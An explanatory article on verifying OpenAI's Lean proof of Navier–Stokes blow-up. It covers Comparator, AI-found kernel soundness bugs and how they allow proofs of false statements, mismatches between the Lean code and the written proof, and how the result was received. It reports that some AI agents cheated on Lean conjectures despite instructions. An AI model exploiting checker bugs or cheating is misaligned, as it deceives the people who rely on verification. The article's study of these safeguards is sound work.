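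7. If the user has asked for it, nanoda also checks the proofs. This is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, so a proof that relies on a bug in one kernel must also get past the other.

In the earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, suppose the challenge defines even numbers with `2 * k` and the solution defines them with `3 * k`. The theorem `even_plus_even` reads the same in both files, but Comparator rejects the solution in step 4 because the two definitions of `IsEven` differ. It would catch a redefined ∞ in the same way, since the exported list contains the symbol's meaning, not the symbol itself.

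A successful Comparator run shows that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file, but only a human reader can decide whether it matches Fefferman's statement C or D. OpenAI's repository comes with its own challenge files, so an outsider who uses them must also read them and any definitions they import from the project. An outsider can instead write a new challenge file from Fefferman's text.

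The README creates a small problem by listing `lake exe cache get` and `lake build` before Comparator. Comparator's guarantee assumes that the user hasn't already compiled the solution, because a malicious tactic could have changed the challenge file during the build. Anyone who trusts the Mathlib download can still run `lake exe cache get`, but a cautious user should then skip `lake build` and let Comparator build the project on a machine that has never compiled it.

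Lean users disagree about how much this matters. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), Jason Rute argued that the rule guards against hacking that was beyond the AI of the time, and that Comparator is the best available checker even for people who break the rule. Henrik Böving, who made Comparator, replied that he could think of more sophisticated attacks. Rute's point about Comparator still holds, but his estimate of AI's abilities was out of date within seven months.

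Comparator can be fiddly to set up. Its usual sandbox needs Linux, and lean4export must match the project's Lean version. In the same discussion, James Hanson got Comparator working only after several failed attempts and a switch to an older version of Lean. The maintainers have since arranged for every Lean release to come with matching versions of both tools.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

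All of this relies on the kernel. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several soundness bugs in it, which are flaws that let it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

Patrick Hulin found a Lean bug, issue #14484, in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes for the version that fixed it on 22 July.

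Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that revealed a more serious bug. Collatz conjectured that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace N with 3N + 1 when it is odd. Kumar's Lean code contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July as issue #14576. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the bug was in how the kernel handled types with parameters. For instance, "list of numbers" is a type whose parameter is "numbers". For some types nested inside others, the kernel dropped any parameter that did not appear in the type's contents, without checking it. An invalid expression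 in that position was enough to derive a contradiction.

Comparator replays proofs in the same kernel, so a proof that exploits this bug could get past it. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did check the neglected parameter but had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs at once, because the expression that Lean's kernel never checked was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Bailey's project had already fixed the nanoda bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

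The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. If that part starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The trick requires Lean to accept the result of compiled code through an extra axiom, which `#print axioms` displays and Comparator rejects.

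In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to a contradiction, found with the company's internal models and described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). In one, the kernel's earlier comparisons could affect whether it treated two expressions as equal. Another let a proof reveal data that Lean's logic requires it to hide, and this also worked against nanoda. The last overflowed a counter in memory, which takes at least 18 GB of free RAM.

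| Bug | What could catch it | Release notes that list the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Issue #14484 | Comparator | 4.33.0 |
| Issue #14576 (Collatz) | up-to-date nanoda | 4.33.0 |
| String function | list of axioms | 4.34.0-rc2 |
| Order of comparisons | nanoda | 4.34.0-rc2 |
| Data hidden in a proof | probably lean4lean, another kernel | 4.34.0-rc2 |
| Memory counter | nanoda | 4.34.0-rc2 |

OpenAI's version of Lean has all six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), dated 21 August, lists the four most recent. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the two from July, and the 4.34 series builds on that version. The first 4.34 release candidate, covered by The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1* (2026), came out on 10 August, after both July fixes. OpenAI's version also has a stricter follow-up to the Collatz fix.

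OpenAI used a release candidate, Lean 4.34.0-rc2, which seems to have caused no problems. The final version came out on 14 September with three further changes, and the two fixes among them concern the editor's display.

Lean could still have an undiscovered bug, but ordinary Lean code is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The Collatz exploit, for example, needed a program that sent a specially constructed type directly to the kernel. An outsider can search the repository for commands that do this, such as `addDecl`. A proof about fluids has little need for them, so any use would deserve a close look.

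The length of OpenAI's proof is also mildly reassuring. If the model had found a way to prove a contradiction in Lean, it could have derived the theorem in one line and would not have needed 230,000. It could still have used such an exploit to prove a single difficult lemma, and replaying the proof in several up-to-date kernels would be a good way to check for that.

### How much do extra kernels help?

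Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written after the Collatz episode, he compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's kernel.

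The record since then is better than this suggests. de Moura reported two days later that nanoda had caught all the additional kernel bugs that Selsam had found by then. Of the three from August, it caught one and was unaffected by another. But people already knew about these bugs when they tried them on nanoda, so Paulson's claim about unprompted detection may still be true. This matters for the Navier–Stokes proof because a second kernel would have stopped most of the known exploits, provided it was up to date.

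In version 4.35.0, Lean's developers added the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. De Moura describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and its consistency proof, under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make the compiled kernel behave incorrectly, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust.

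Even if the kernel is perfect, the proof can be trusted only if Lean's logic is consistent. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set, is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this set theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. C should be expressible as such a statement, because a smooth function is determined by its values at rational points. A mathematician who accepts this set theory therefore has no additional reason to distrust Lean's logic on Navier–Stokes.

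Rechecking the proof should be quick. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At the same rate per line, OpenAI's code would add about ten seconds, though AI-written proofs may take longer per line to check than Mathlib's.

The main obstacle is that OpenAI used the Lean version just before the one that introduced `lake check`. Someone would have to move the project to Lean 4.35.0 or later, or export the proofs and run the other kernels separately. Moving it may require repairs, since one of the files that Artificial Wasteland tested stopped compiling at that version change. `lake check` also lists the axioms used anywhere in the exported code, including in Lean's own basic library, so an unfamiliar axiom in its output might not be used in the Navier–Stokes proof. Running `#print axioms` on OpenAI's two theorems would show whether either depends on it.

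## Does the Lean proof confirm the written proof?

If an outsider runs all these checks and they succeed, statements C and D follow from Lean's three standard axioms. That does not by itself show that OpenAI's 166-page paper is correct, because the Lean proof may not follow the same argument. Scientific American, however, reported OpenAI's statement that Lean had certified the proof, which in the magazine's words "all but guarantees its correctness". The Next Web called the code a formalization "of the argument".

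In October 2026, Bastounis and colleagues argued that this further step is a mistake. They compared two estimates in the paper with the closest Lean code and found that the code proves different estimates, by somewhat different methods. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true, but deny that it shows that the paper's own argument is sound.

### Proving a theorem and translating a text

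People use the word autoformalization for two jobs. In *proving a theorem*, an AI receives a correct Lean statement of the theorem and a written proof for guidance. It succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of that statement that compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. In *translating a text*, the AI must preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and proof, so replacing a lemma with a different true one counts as a failure, even though Lean accepts it. Hales describes autoformalization as an AI reading a paper and outputting the formal proof, which could mean either job.

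Bastounis and colleagues describe proving a theorem as a loop in which the AI writes a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop compares the Lean proof with the written one. If a written step is false, Lean will never accept an exact translation of it, so the AI must write something else to get the proof accepted.

They demonstrated this on GPT-6 Astra with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They supplied a deliberately wrong proof that takes −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and treats both factors as nonnegative. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the polynomial is 1, but the wrong product is −1. The proof is also wrong that both factors are nonnegative, because x − 1 is negative for every x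 below 1.

They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, and it returned a correct proof with the right multiplicities. A proof of that kind can be very short:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` proves identities by multiplying out both sides. It would fail on the wrong factorization, so Lean can catch this error, but only if someone submits the wrong line. The finished file contains no trace of the error, so a user who checked only that the file compiles might well conclude that the original proof was correct.

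In another test, the written proof was correct, but GPT-6 Astra proved the theorem differently in Lean. The theorem is that for a real symmetric matrix A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof switches to a basis in which A is diagonal and rewrites the sum as the sum of A's squared eigenvalues. The model instead used the symmetry of A to rewrite it as the sum of A's squared entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues 3 and −1 give 9 + 1 = 10, and the entries give 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof is arguably better because it doesn't need eigenvalues, but it would have compiled even if the diagonalization in the written proof had been wrong.

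### Four derivatives or five

The simpler of the two mismatches in OpenAI's proof is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation that OpenAI solves on an auxiliary torus in every correction cycle. Write N for the operator on the left side of that equation, which differentiates along the direction (√2 − 1, 1), and N⁻¹F for the solution with average zero. The lemma bounds the solution in terms of the known error F. The Cʳ norm of a function is the largest absolute value that the function or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. With that notation, the written estimate (8.19) and its closest Lean counterpart are:

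```
written proof:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ in C^m   ≤   C_m · ‖F‖ in C^(m+4)
Lean proof:      ‖N⁻¹F‖ in C^m   ≤   K_m · ‖F‖ in C^(m+5)
```

So controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the code.

To see where these numbers come from, recall that solving the equation divides each wave in F, with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂), by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, apart from a factor of 2πi. For k = (12, −5) that number is

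```
(√2 − 1) · 12 − 5   ≈   4.971 − 5   ≈   −0.029
```

and dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times as large. Higher frequencies come closer still to zero:

| k | Length of k | Divisor | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, −5) | 13.0 | −0.0294 | 34 |
| (29, −12) | 31.4 | 0.0122 | 82 |
| (70, −29) | 75.8 | −0.0051 | 198 |

These are among the worst cases, and in each the amplification is about 2.6 times the length of k. This illustrates the divisor bound, by which the amplification from dividing by N is at most a constant times the frequency.

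The smoothness of F has to pay for this. Differentiating a wave s times multiplies it by roughly |k|ˢ. If the derivatives of F up to order s are bounded, the wave with frequency k can therefore have a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−s). Bounding m derivatives of N⁻¹F means adding up, over all k, the product of three factors:

```
(1 + |k|)^m        from the m derivatives of the solution
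(1 + |k|)^1        from the small divisor
(1 + |k|)^(−s)     from the smoothness of F
```

The sum of (1 + |k|)^(−p) over all frequencies k has to be finite. In the plane, the number of frequencies with length close to r grows in proportion to r, so this sum behaves like the sum of r · r^(−p) over r = 1, 2, 3, …. For p = 2 that is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the smallest whole number that works is p = 3. Since p = s − m − 1, this requires s = m + 4, with one derivative for the divisor and three for the sum. This is the full proof of (8.19) in OpenAI's paper.

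GPT-6 Astra instead used p = 4, which gives s = m + 5. It may have done so for convenience. The Lean code measures a frequency by 1 + |k₁| + |k₂|, whose fourth power is at least (1 + |k₁|)²(1 + |k₂|)², so the double sum splits into two copies of the series of inverse squares. The same method with p = 3 leads to fractional powers, which are awkward to handle in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found the same 5 in other theorems, such as `inverse_finiteJets` and `mixedJet_inverse_bound`, so it was evidently a consistent choice rather than a typing error.

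### Does the extra derivative matter?

The functions in Lemma 8.6 are smooth, so the right-hand sides of (8.19) and the Lean estimate are both finite for every m. The difference between the estimates would matter if F had only four derivatives, because (8.19) would still bound the size of N⁻¹F and the Lean estimate would not.

Both estimates are also very loose. For example, if F is the single wave cos(2π(12y₁ − 5y₂)), then N⁻¹F is a sine wave of height 5.4, while the C⁴ norm of F is about 32 million and its C⁵ norm is about 2.4 billion. Either estimate is enough for a proof that needs only some finite bound.

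An argument that loses derivatives in each cycle can fail if it repeats infinitely often on functions with only finitely many derivatives. Smooth functions have infinitely many, so losing four per cycle is no safer than losing five. A subtler worry is that each derivative might lose some power of the remaining time τ, which could reduce the small gain from each cycle. If so, the Lean proof would have been harder to complete, but it still reaches the theorem.

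The calculation above is essentially the complete proof of the written estimate, and it is correct, so the mismatch doesn't indicate an error. The paper could use m + 5 instead, with different constants. OpenAI's construction has to control every derivative of the force anyway, so later steps probably don't depend on the exact number.

### Two routes to the pressure bound

The mismatch in (10.19) goes deeper. This estimate belongs to the uniqueness argument, Lemma 10.5, where w is the difference between the constructed flow and a competing one and π is the difference of their pressures. OpenAI has to show that the pressure term in the shell at distance R is small. Two quantities measure w inside that distance:

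```
A_R = ( ∫ χ_R |∇w|² )^(1/2)        B_R = ( ∫ |φ_R⁴ w|⁶ )^(1/6)
```

Here φ_R is the cutoff φ(x/R) and χ_R is its eighth power. A_R is large when w varies steeply, and B_R is large when w itself is large. The pressure term is at most

```
written proof:   (C/R) · [ (B_R + 1) · B_R^(1/2)  +  R^(−3/4) · B_R^(3/4) ]

Lean proof:      C · [ (B_R^(1/2) + 1) · (A_R/R + 1/R²)  +  R^(−7/4) · B_R^(3/4) ]
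```

with a constant C that doesn't depend on R. After multiplying out, the last terms are identical. The rest differs, and A_R appears only in the Lean version.

Both proofs write the pressure as two Riesz transforms of the products gᵢⱼ, and both use Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product fg by the Lᵖ norm of f times the L^q norm of g. Here 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the Lᵖ norm of f is (∫|f|ᵖ)^(1/p).

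In the written proof, the Riesz transforms stay on gᵢⱼ, and OpenAI bounds the result in L^(3/2). The transforms are bounded on L^(3/2) by a standard theorem, so it is enough to bound gᵢⱼ itself. The relevant part of gᵢⱼ is roughly w times either w or the constructed flow u. Bounding one factor in L⁶ and the other in L² gives an L^(3/2) bound of order B_R + 1, because 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. This part is multiplied by w times the gradient of the cutoff, which is bounded in L³. Interpolating the L³ norm of w between L² and L⁶ gives a factor of B_R^(1/2), and the gradient of the cutoff contributes 1/R.

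GPT-6 Astra put the transforms on the other half and chose the exponents 6/5 and 6. It then had to bound the L⁶ norm of the Riesz transforms of the product of w and the cutoff's gradient. The Sobolev inequality bounds this norm in terms of the L² norm of a gradient. The gradient can move inside the transforms, and the transforms don't increase the L² norm, so it is enough to bound the gradient of the product in L². By the product rule, this gradient has a term with a derivative on w, which gives A_R/R, and a term with two derivatives on the cutoff, which gives 1/R². GPT-6 Astra bounded the L^(6/5) norm of the half with gᵢⱼ by B_R^(1/2) + 1, using an interpolation between L² and L⁶ that does not appear in the written lemma.

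| | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riesz transforms act on | the products gᵢⱼ | w times the cutoff's gradient |
| Exponents in Hölder's inequality | 3/2 and 3 | 6/5 and 6 |
| Boundedness of the transforms | on L^(3/2), by citation | on L², with proof |
| Power of φ_R that moves past the transforms | 4 | 2 |
| The bound holds at | almost every time | every time |

The bottom row favours the Lean proof, which shows that the pressure term changes continuously in time, so there are no exceptional moments.

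Neither bound implies the other. With R = 1,000 and every constant set to 1, they give:

| A_R | B_R | Written bound | Lean bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The middle row represents a flow with fine, shallow ripples, which has steep gradients but is nowhere large. The Sobolev inequality bounds B_R in terms of A_R, but no reverse inequality holds, so the written bound doesn't follow from the Lean one. The bottom row shows that the Lean bound can also be smaller than the written one.

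Both bounds are sufficient for the uniqueness argument, because the viscous term can absorb either one up to a remainder that vanishes as R grows. The viscous term contains A_R². If B_R is replaced by its Sobolev bound, a constant times A_R + 1/R, the highest power of A_R in either estimate is 3/2, which is below 2. The remainder shrinks at least as fast as R^(−4/3) in the written version and R^(−2) in the Lean version.

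### What a working Lean proof implies about the paper

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They warn in their abstract that verifying an autoformalized proof "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. The cubic polynomial proves that this is logically possible, but the warning seems too strong as a description of OpenAI's proof.

The Lean proof rules out the worst possibility, that the paper's theorem is false. It also follows the paper closely enough for outsiders to match cutoffs, products and lemmas by name. If one of the shared steps were false, GPT-6 Astra could not have proved it in Lean and would have needed a replacement. Replacing a wrong factorization of a cubic takes seconds, but repairing a serious flaw in the construction of the vortex would have required new research, which probably would not have fit into the 17 hours the whole formalization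 took. So the Lean proof is good evidence that the paper has no hard-to-repair flaw in the parts that the Lean proof follows.

The Lean proof is much weaker evidence about small errors. The paper could contain a wrong exponent, a missing hypothesis or a lemma that fails in one special case, and the AI could have silently fixed each of them while formalizing the proof. OpenAI's README doesn't list where the code departs from the text. Nobody outside the company knows how many departures there are, or whether any of them corrected an error.

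The two known departures look harmless, since neither gives any reason to think GPT-6 Astra had run into a mistake. One is a slightly wasteful count, and the other avoids a textbook theorem that the written proof cites. But two estimates are a small sample from 166 pages. Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual comparison as delicate and very time-consuming, and they link to an experiment to find more mismatches. They have looked only briefly at the Lean version of the Euler proof, but consider substantial mistranslations there very likely.

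GPT-6 Astra was much faster at finding them. The published screenshots show that it found the mismatch in (8.19) in 3 minutes 24 seconds and the one in (10.19) in 3 minutes 8 seconds. Both prompts told the model that the users were concerned about an unfaithful translation, which encourages it to report one. These two mismatches are real, because the `+ 5` and the extra term are in the Lean code, but a neutral prompt would be better for a wider search.

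### Should a formal proof copy the paper?

OpenAI's README describes the code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers. Bastounis and colleagues quote this sentence and ask whether the code is a faithful translation of the paper. Read literally, the sentence refers only to the results, and the Lean proof establishes those, though not quite all of them if every numbered lemma counts as a result. OpenAI's announcement is no clearer, since it mentions "both a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean" without specifying what was formalized.

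A Lean proof may differ from the written proof for good reasons. People who formalize by hand often change the argument to avoid months of library work, as Weinan Wang did to get around the Stokes operator. To follow the written pressure estimate, GPT-6 Astra would first have had to prove in Lean that Riesz transforms are bounded on L^(3/2). That result would be a welcome addition to Mathlib, but it would not have made the theorem more certain. Kevin Buzzard's four questions in the Xena Project's post require the formal statement to match the informal one, but they don't require the two proofs to follow the same steps.

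The case for copying is that mathematicians will read the paper's 166 pages rather than the 230,000 lines of Lean, and will reuse its lemmas. Someone who applies (8.19) to a function with exactly four derivatives is relying on a statement that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues add that a wrong written proof with a Lean certificate would mislead people about why the theorem is true, and would end up in the training data of later AI models.

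Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician in Saint-Étienne who helps maintain Mathlib, makes a different argument. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that formalizing mathematics produces a scientific output whose content is the understanding itself. On that view, a formal proof that takes a different route from the written proof records someone else's understanding, though in this case it may not record anyone's.

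OpenAI could try to avoid the problem by translating the Lean proof back into English and publishing that. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation could be unfaithful too, and that someone would still have to compare it with the original. Their objection is decisive against using the translation to certify the existing paper. But the translation would be a better start than the existing paper towards a readable proof that matches the code, because the translator would at least be trying to describe what Lean checked.

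For most purposes, then, the mismatch affects only which proof should be called machine-checked. Lean has checked a proof of the theorem. The paper's proof closely resembles it but has not itself been checked, so a referee still has to read the paper's proof.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in general. They show that a perfectly reliable translator would have to solve a problem harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program ever stops. No algorithm can do that correctly for every program.

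In their example, a textbook author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p(n, x₁, …, x_k). The author defines n\* as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k, sets r = 1/(n\* + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then n\* and r don't exist, so the remark refers to nothing and a faithful translator would have to decline to translate it.

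If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so n\* doesn't exist. A careless Lean version can define n\* with `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers or, by convention, 0 if the set is empty, which is another junk value. Lean then sets r = 1 and accepts the remark. If p = x₁ + x₂ + 1 − n instead, there is no solution for n = 0, so n\* is 0 and r is 1. The same kind of code would then be a faithful translation, and Lean compiles it in both cases.

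Telling such cases apart is harder than solving the halting problem. A theorem about whole-number equations makes it possible to encode any program as a polynomial p, so that p = 0 has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Then n\* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. With a box that solves the halting problem, you could check input 0, then 1, then 2. If the program runs forever on some input, you would eventually find out, but if it stops on every input, you would keep checking forever and never know. The proof works for polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" give problems at every higher level of difficulty.

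The theorem rules out a translator that always finishes and is right about every possible text, but it has little bearing on a single paper. Whether n\* exists for a particular polynomial is a single question, and often an easy one, as in both examples above. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but OpenAI's model found a proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up. If the limit were a reason to distrust AI translators, it would be an equal reason to distrust human referees, who can't solve the halting problem either.

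A translator can also avoid mistakes by sometimes giving up. Lean's `Nat.find` function returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that always used it for definitions like n\* might search forever for that proof, but it would never turn an empty remark into a theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that an AI must admit when it doesn't know, and their impossibility result doesn't apply to an AI that does so.

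OpenAI's paper contains a harmless case of the same issue. N⁻¹F can be a solution only if F has average zero, which Lemma 8.6 assumes. The Lean bound doesn't have this hypothesis, presumably because the code defines the inverse by a formula that gives a function for any F. If the average of F isn't zero, that function doesn't solve the equation, so a reader should check that the code proves the average is zero wherever it uses the function as a solution.

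In the paper's most worrying example, an AI translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and Lean can prove both, so the file compiles despite the mistranslation.

Something similar seems to have happened on a large scale. In May 2026, a Meta project called ATLAS translated large parts of 26 textbooks, which Hales lists among the milestones of autoformalization. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the files. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry folder, ATLAS had succeeded on exactly the material already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models.

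ATLAS shows how much more can go wrong when an AI writes the statements as well as the proofs. People use a library for its statements, so a wrong one misleads them. In the Navier–Stokes project, by contrast, a wrong intermediate statement doesn't harm the final theorem, because the kernel would reject any later step that needed more than the lemma provides.

### How people responded

News coverage often made stronger claims than the paper did. Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad.com, presented the extra derivative as an error in the Lean formalization and left open whether OpenAI would revise it. The code needs no repair, because an estimate with m + 5 is true and sufficient. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, told Greek readers that the discrepancies cast doubt on the proof's validity, although the article's summary also correctly explains that Lean may have checked a different argument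 from the one people read.

The mathematicians were more careful. "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," Hansen told Reed, adding that they didn't call it correct either. Fabian Circelli complained that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". That is a fair warning about the paper, but the kernel has checked the logic of the theorem's Lean proof more thoroughly than any referee could, so people need to review only the formal statement.

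Neither OpenAI nor Lean's developers appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to a reply from Lean users is how they have since described the result. Hales, writing the day after Reed's article, counts the theorem as formalized. Buzzard's post for the Xena Project a month later treats the question as one about statements. Both positions are compatible with what Bastounis and colleagues found, because a theorem can have a formal proof that differs from its published one.

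OpenAI could clear up most of the confusion by adding a table to the repository that links each numbered result in the paper to its Lean counterpart and notes any differences. If GPT-6 Astra worked at the same speed as it did on (8.19) and (10.19), a first pass over a hundred results would take between five and six hours. Checking its answers by hand would take much longer.

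## Is a computer-checked proof enough for mathematicians and the Clay Institute?

A referee still has to read the written proof, but within a day many people were treating the problem as solved. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told the magazine, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." The next day Hannah Fry, a mathematician whose PhD was on the Navier–Stokes equations, told Freiberger that she was "taking a moment to mourn the equations".

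Nobody could have worked through 166 pages of new analysis that quickly. Fefferman and Fry didn't say why they believed the result, but the Lean proof is a likely reason. Experts had also come to expect a singularity, which helped. Diego Córdoba told Quanta that ten years earlier nobody believed Navier–Stokes had one. Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computers to find a blow-up of the Euler equations inside a cylinder. Experts would probably have been more suspicious of a Lean proof that fluids always stay smooth.

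Some reactions were more guarded. Quanta added the condition "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Córdoba, whose methods came closest to the goal before AI, told Howlett, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* warned that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted the claim.

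In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook complained on 9 September that he had seen no discussion of the Lean proof. Quanta and Scientific American had both briefly mentioned it the day before. Readers of Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity discussed it at greater length. One didn't seriously doubt the theorem but wanted to know how certain a Lean proof alone could make it. Another, who had asked better-informed people, replied that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in adversarial examples and that a badly translated problem statement is a likelier source of error. This reader presumed that the translation had been checked carefully by then for Navier-Stokes.

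That "presumably" is a weak point in the quick acceptance of the result. People can come to trust a Lean proof because everyone assumes somebody else has run Kevin Buzzard's tests, and no outsider appears to have published a build log. A third reader suspected that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might exploit a bug to make the proof work. This is plausible, since according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated after being told not to. There is no sign that GPT-6 Astra cheated.

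### Checked first, readable later

Before OpenAI began its search, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a private capacity, had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations under a smooth force. They produced it with help from several AI models, and it had passed Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read".

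Usually mathematicians understand a proof first and become certain of it gradually, as they and others check the details. Buckmaster and Alpöge were certain first and then had to work out what their proof was doing. They had planned to take longer over a readable paper, but when word of their progress reached OpenAI they decided to publish early. Just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released three blow-up results, all with smooth forces and Lean proofs:

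- the incompressible porous medium equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand
- the two-dimensional Boussinesq system, in which differences in density make some parts of a fluid rise and others sink
- the three-dimensional Euler equations.

They held back a fourth result, on the hypo-dissipative Navier–Stokes equations, because Lean hadn't finished checking it. Ordinary viscosity damps a wave of frequency k at a rate proportional to k². The hypo-dissipative equations use a smaller power of k, so friction is weaker and blow-up should be easier to produce. With a power of 1, for example, a wave of frequency 1,000 would die out a thousand times more slowly than under ordinary viscosity.

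The fourth result had no presentable write-up, but neither did the Euler paper, and they released that anyway. Buckmaster called it "AI slop" and apologized for it. So they seem to have chosen what to publish based on the Lean check. Fortnow concluded that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

Lean works well as a time-stamp, because a public file that compiles shows that its authors had a proof by the date it was posted, even if nobody can yet follow it. This gave Buckmaster and Alpöge an advantage over OpenAI for part of 8 September, when OpenAI had described a more famous result to reporters on a call but had not yet released the proof. The advantage ended soon afterwards, when OpenAI published its paper and Lean code.

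A Lean proof doesn't record where its ideas came from, so it can't settle the dispute over credit. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work, including material they had put into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, and it recognizes the pair's priority on forced Euler. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

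Fast checking also affects what researchers are willing to share. Willison quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields medalist, who warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on a problem someone else is working on. Tao also warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. A time-stamped Lean proof gives them some protection, but it encourages them to publish as soon as the code compiles, when the paper may still be unreadable.

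### Where a Lean proof fits into the Clay rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded three days after OpenAI's release with its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). The institute shared the excitement that someone had "apparently" settled the problem, called its process for judging solutions "deliberately unhurried", and promised updates. None appears to have followed by early December.

The full procedure is in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a set of rules that its board approved in 2018:

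1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or another outlet that Clay approves, publishes a complete solution.
2. At least two years pass, during which the solution has to survive rigorous examination by mathematicians around the world.
3. Clay decides whether mathematicians generally accept the solution. It can consider the papers, conferences and awards devoted to it, along with any other signs of consensus.
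4. If Clay thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field.
5. Clay decides whether to award the prize, and to whom.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules contain nothing about proof assistants or AI, and the institute has not revised them since the release. In late November, its page introducing them, *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, still gave the 2018 version and the same three preconditions: publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

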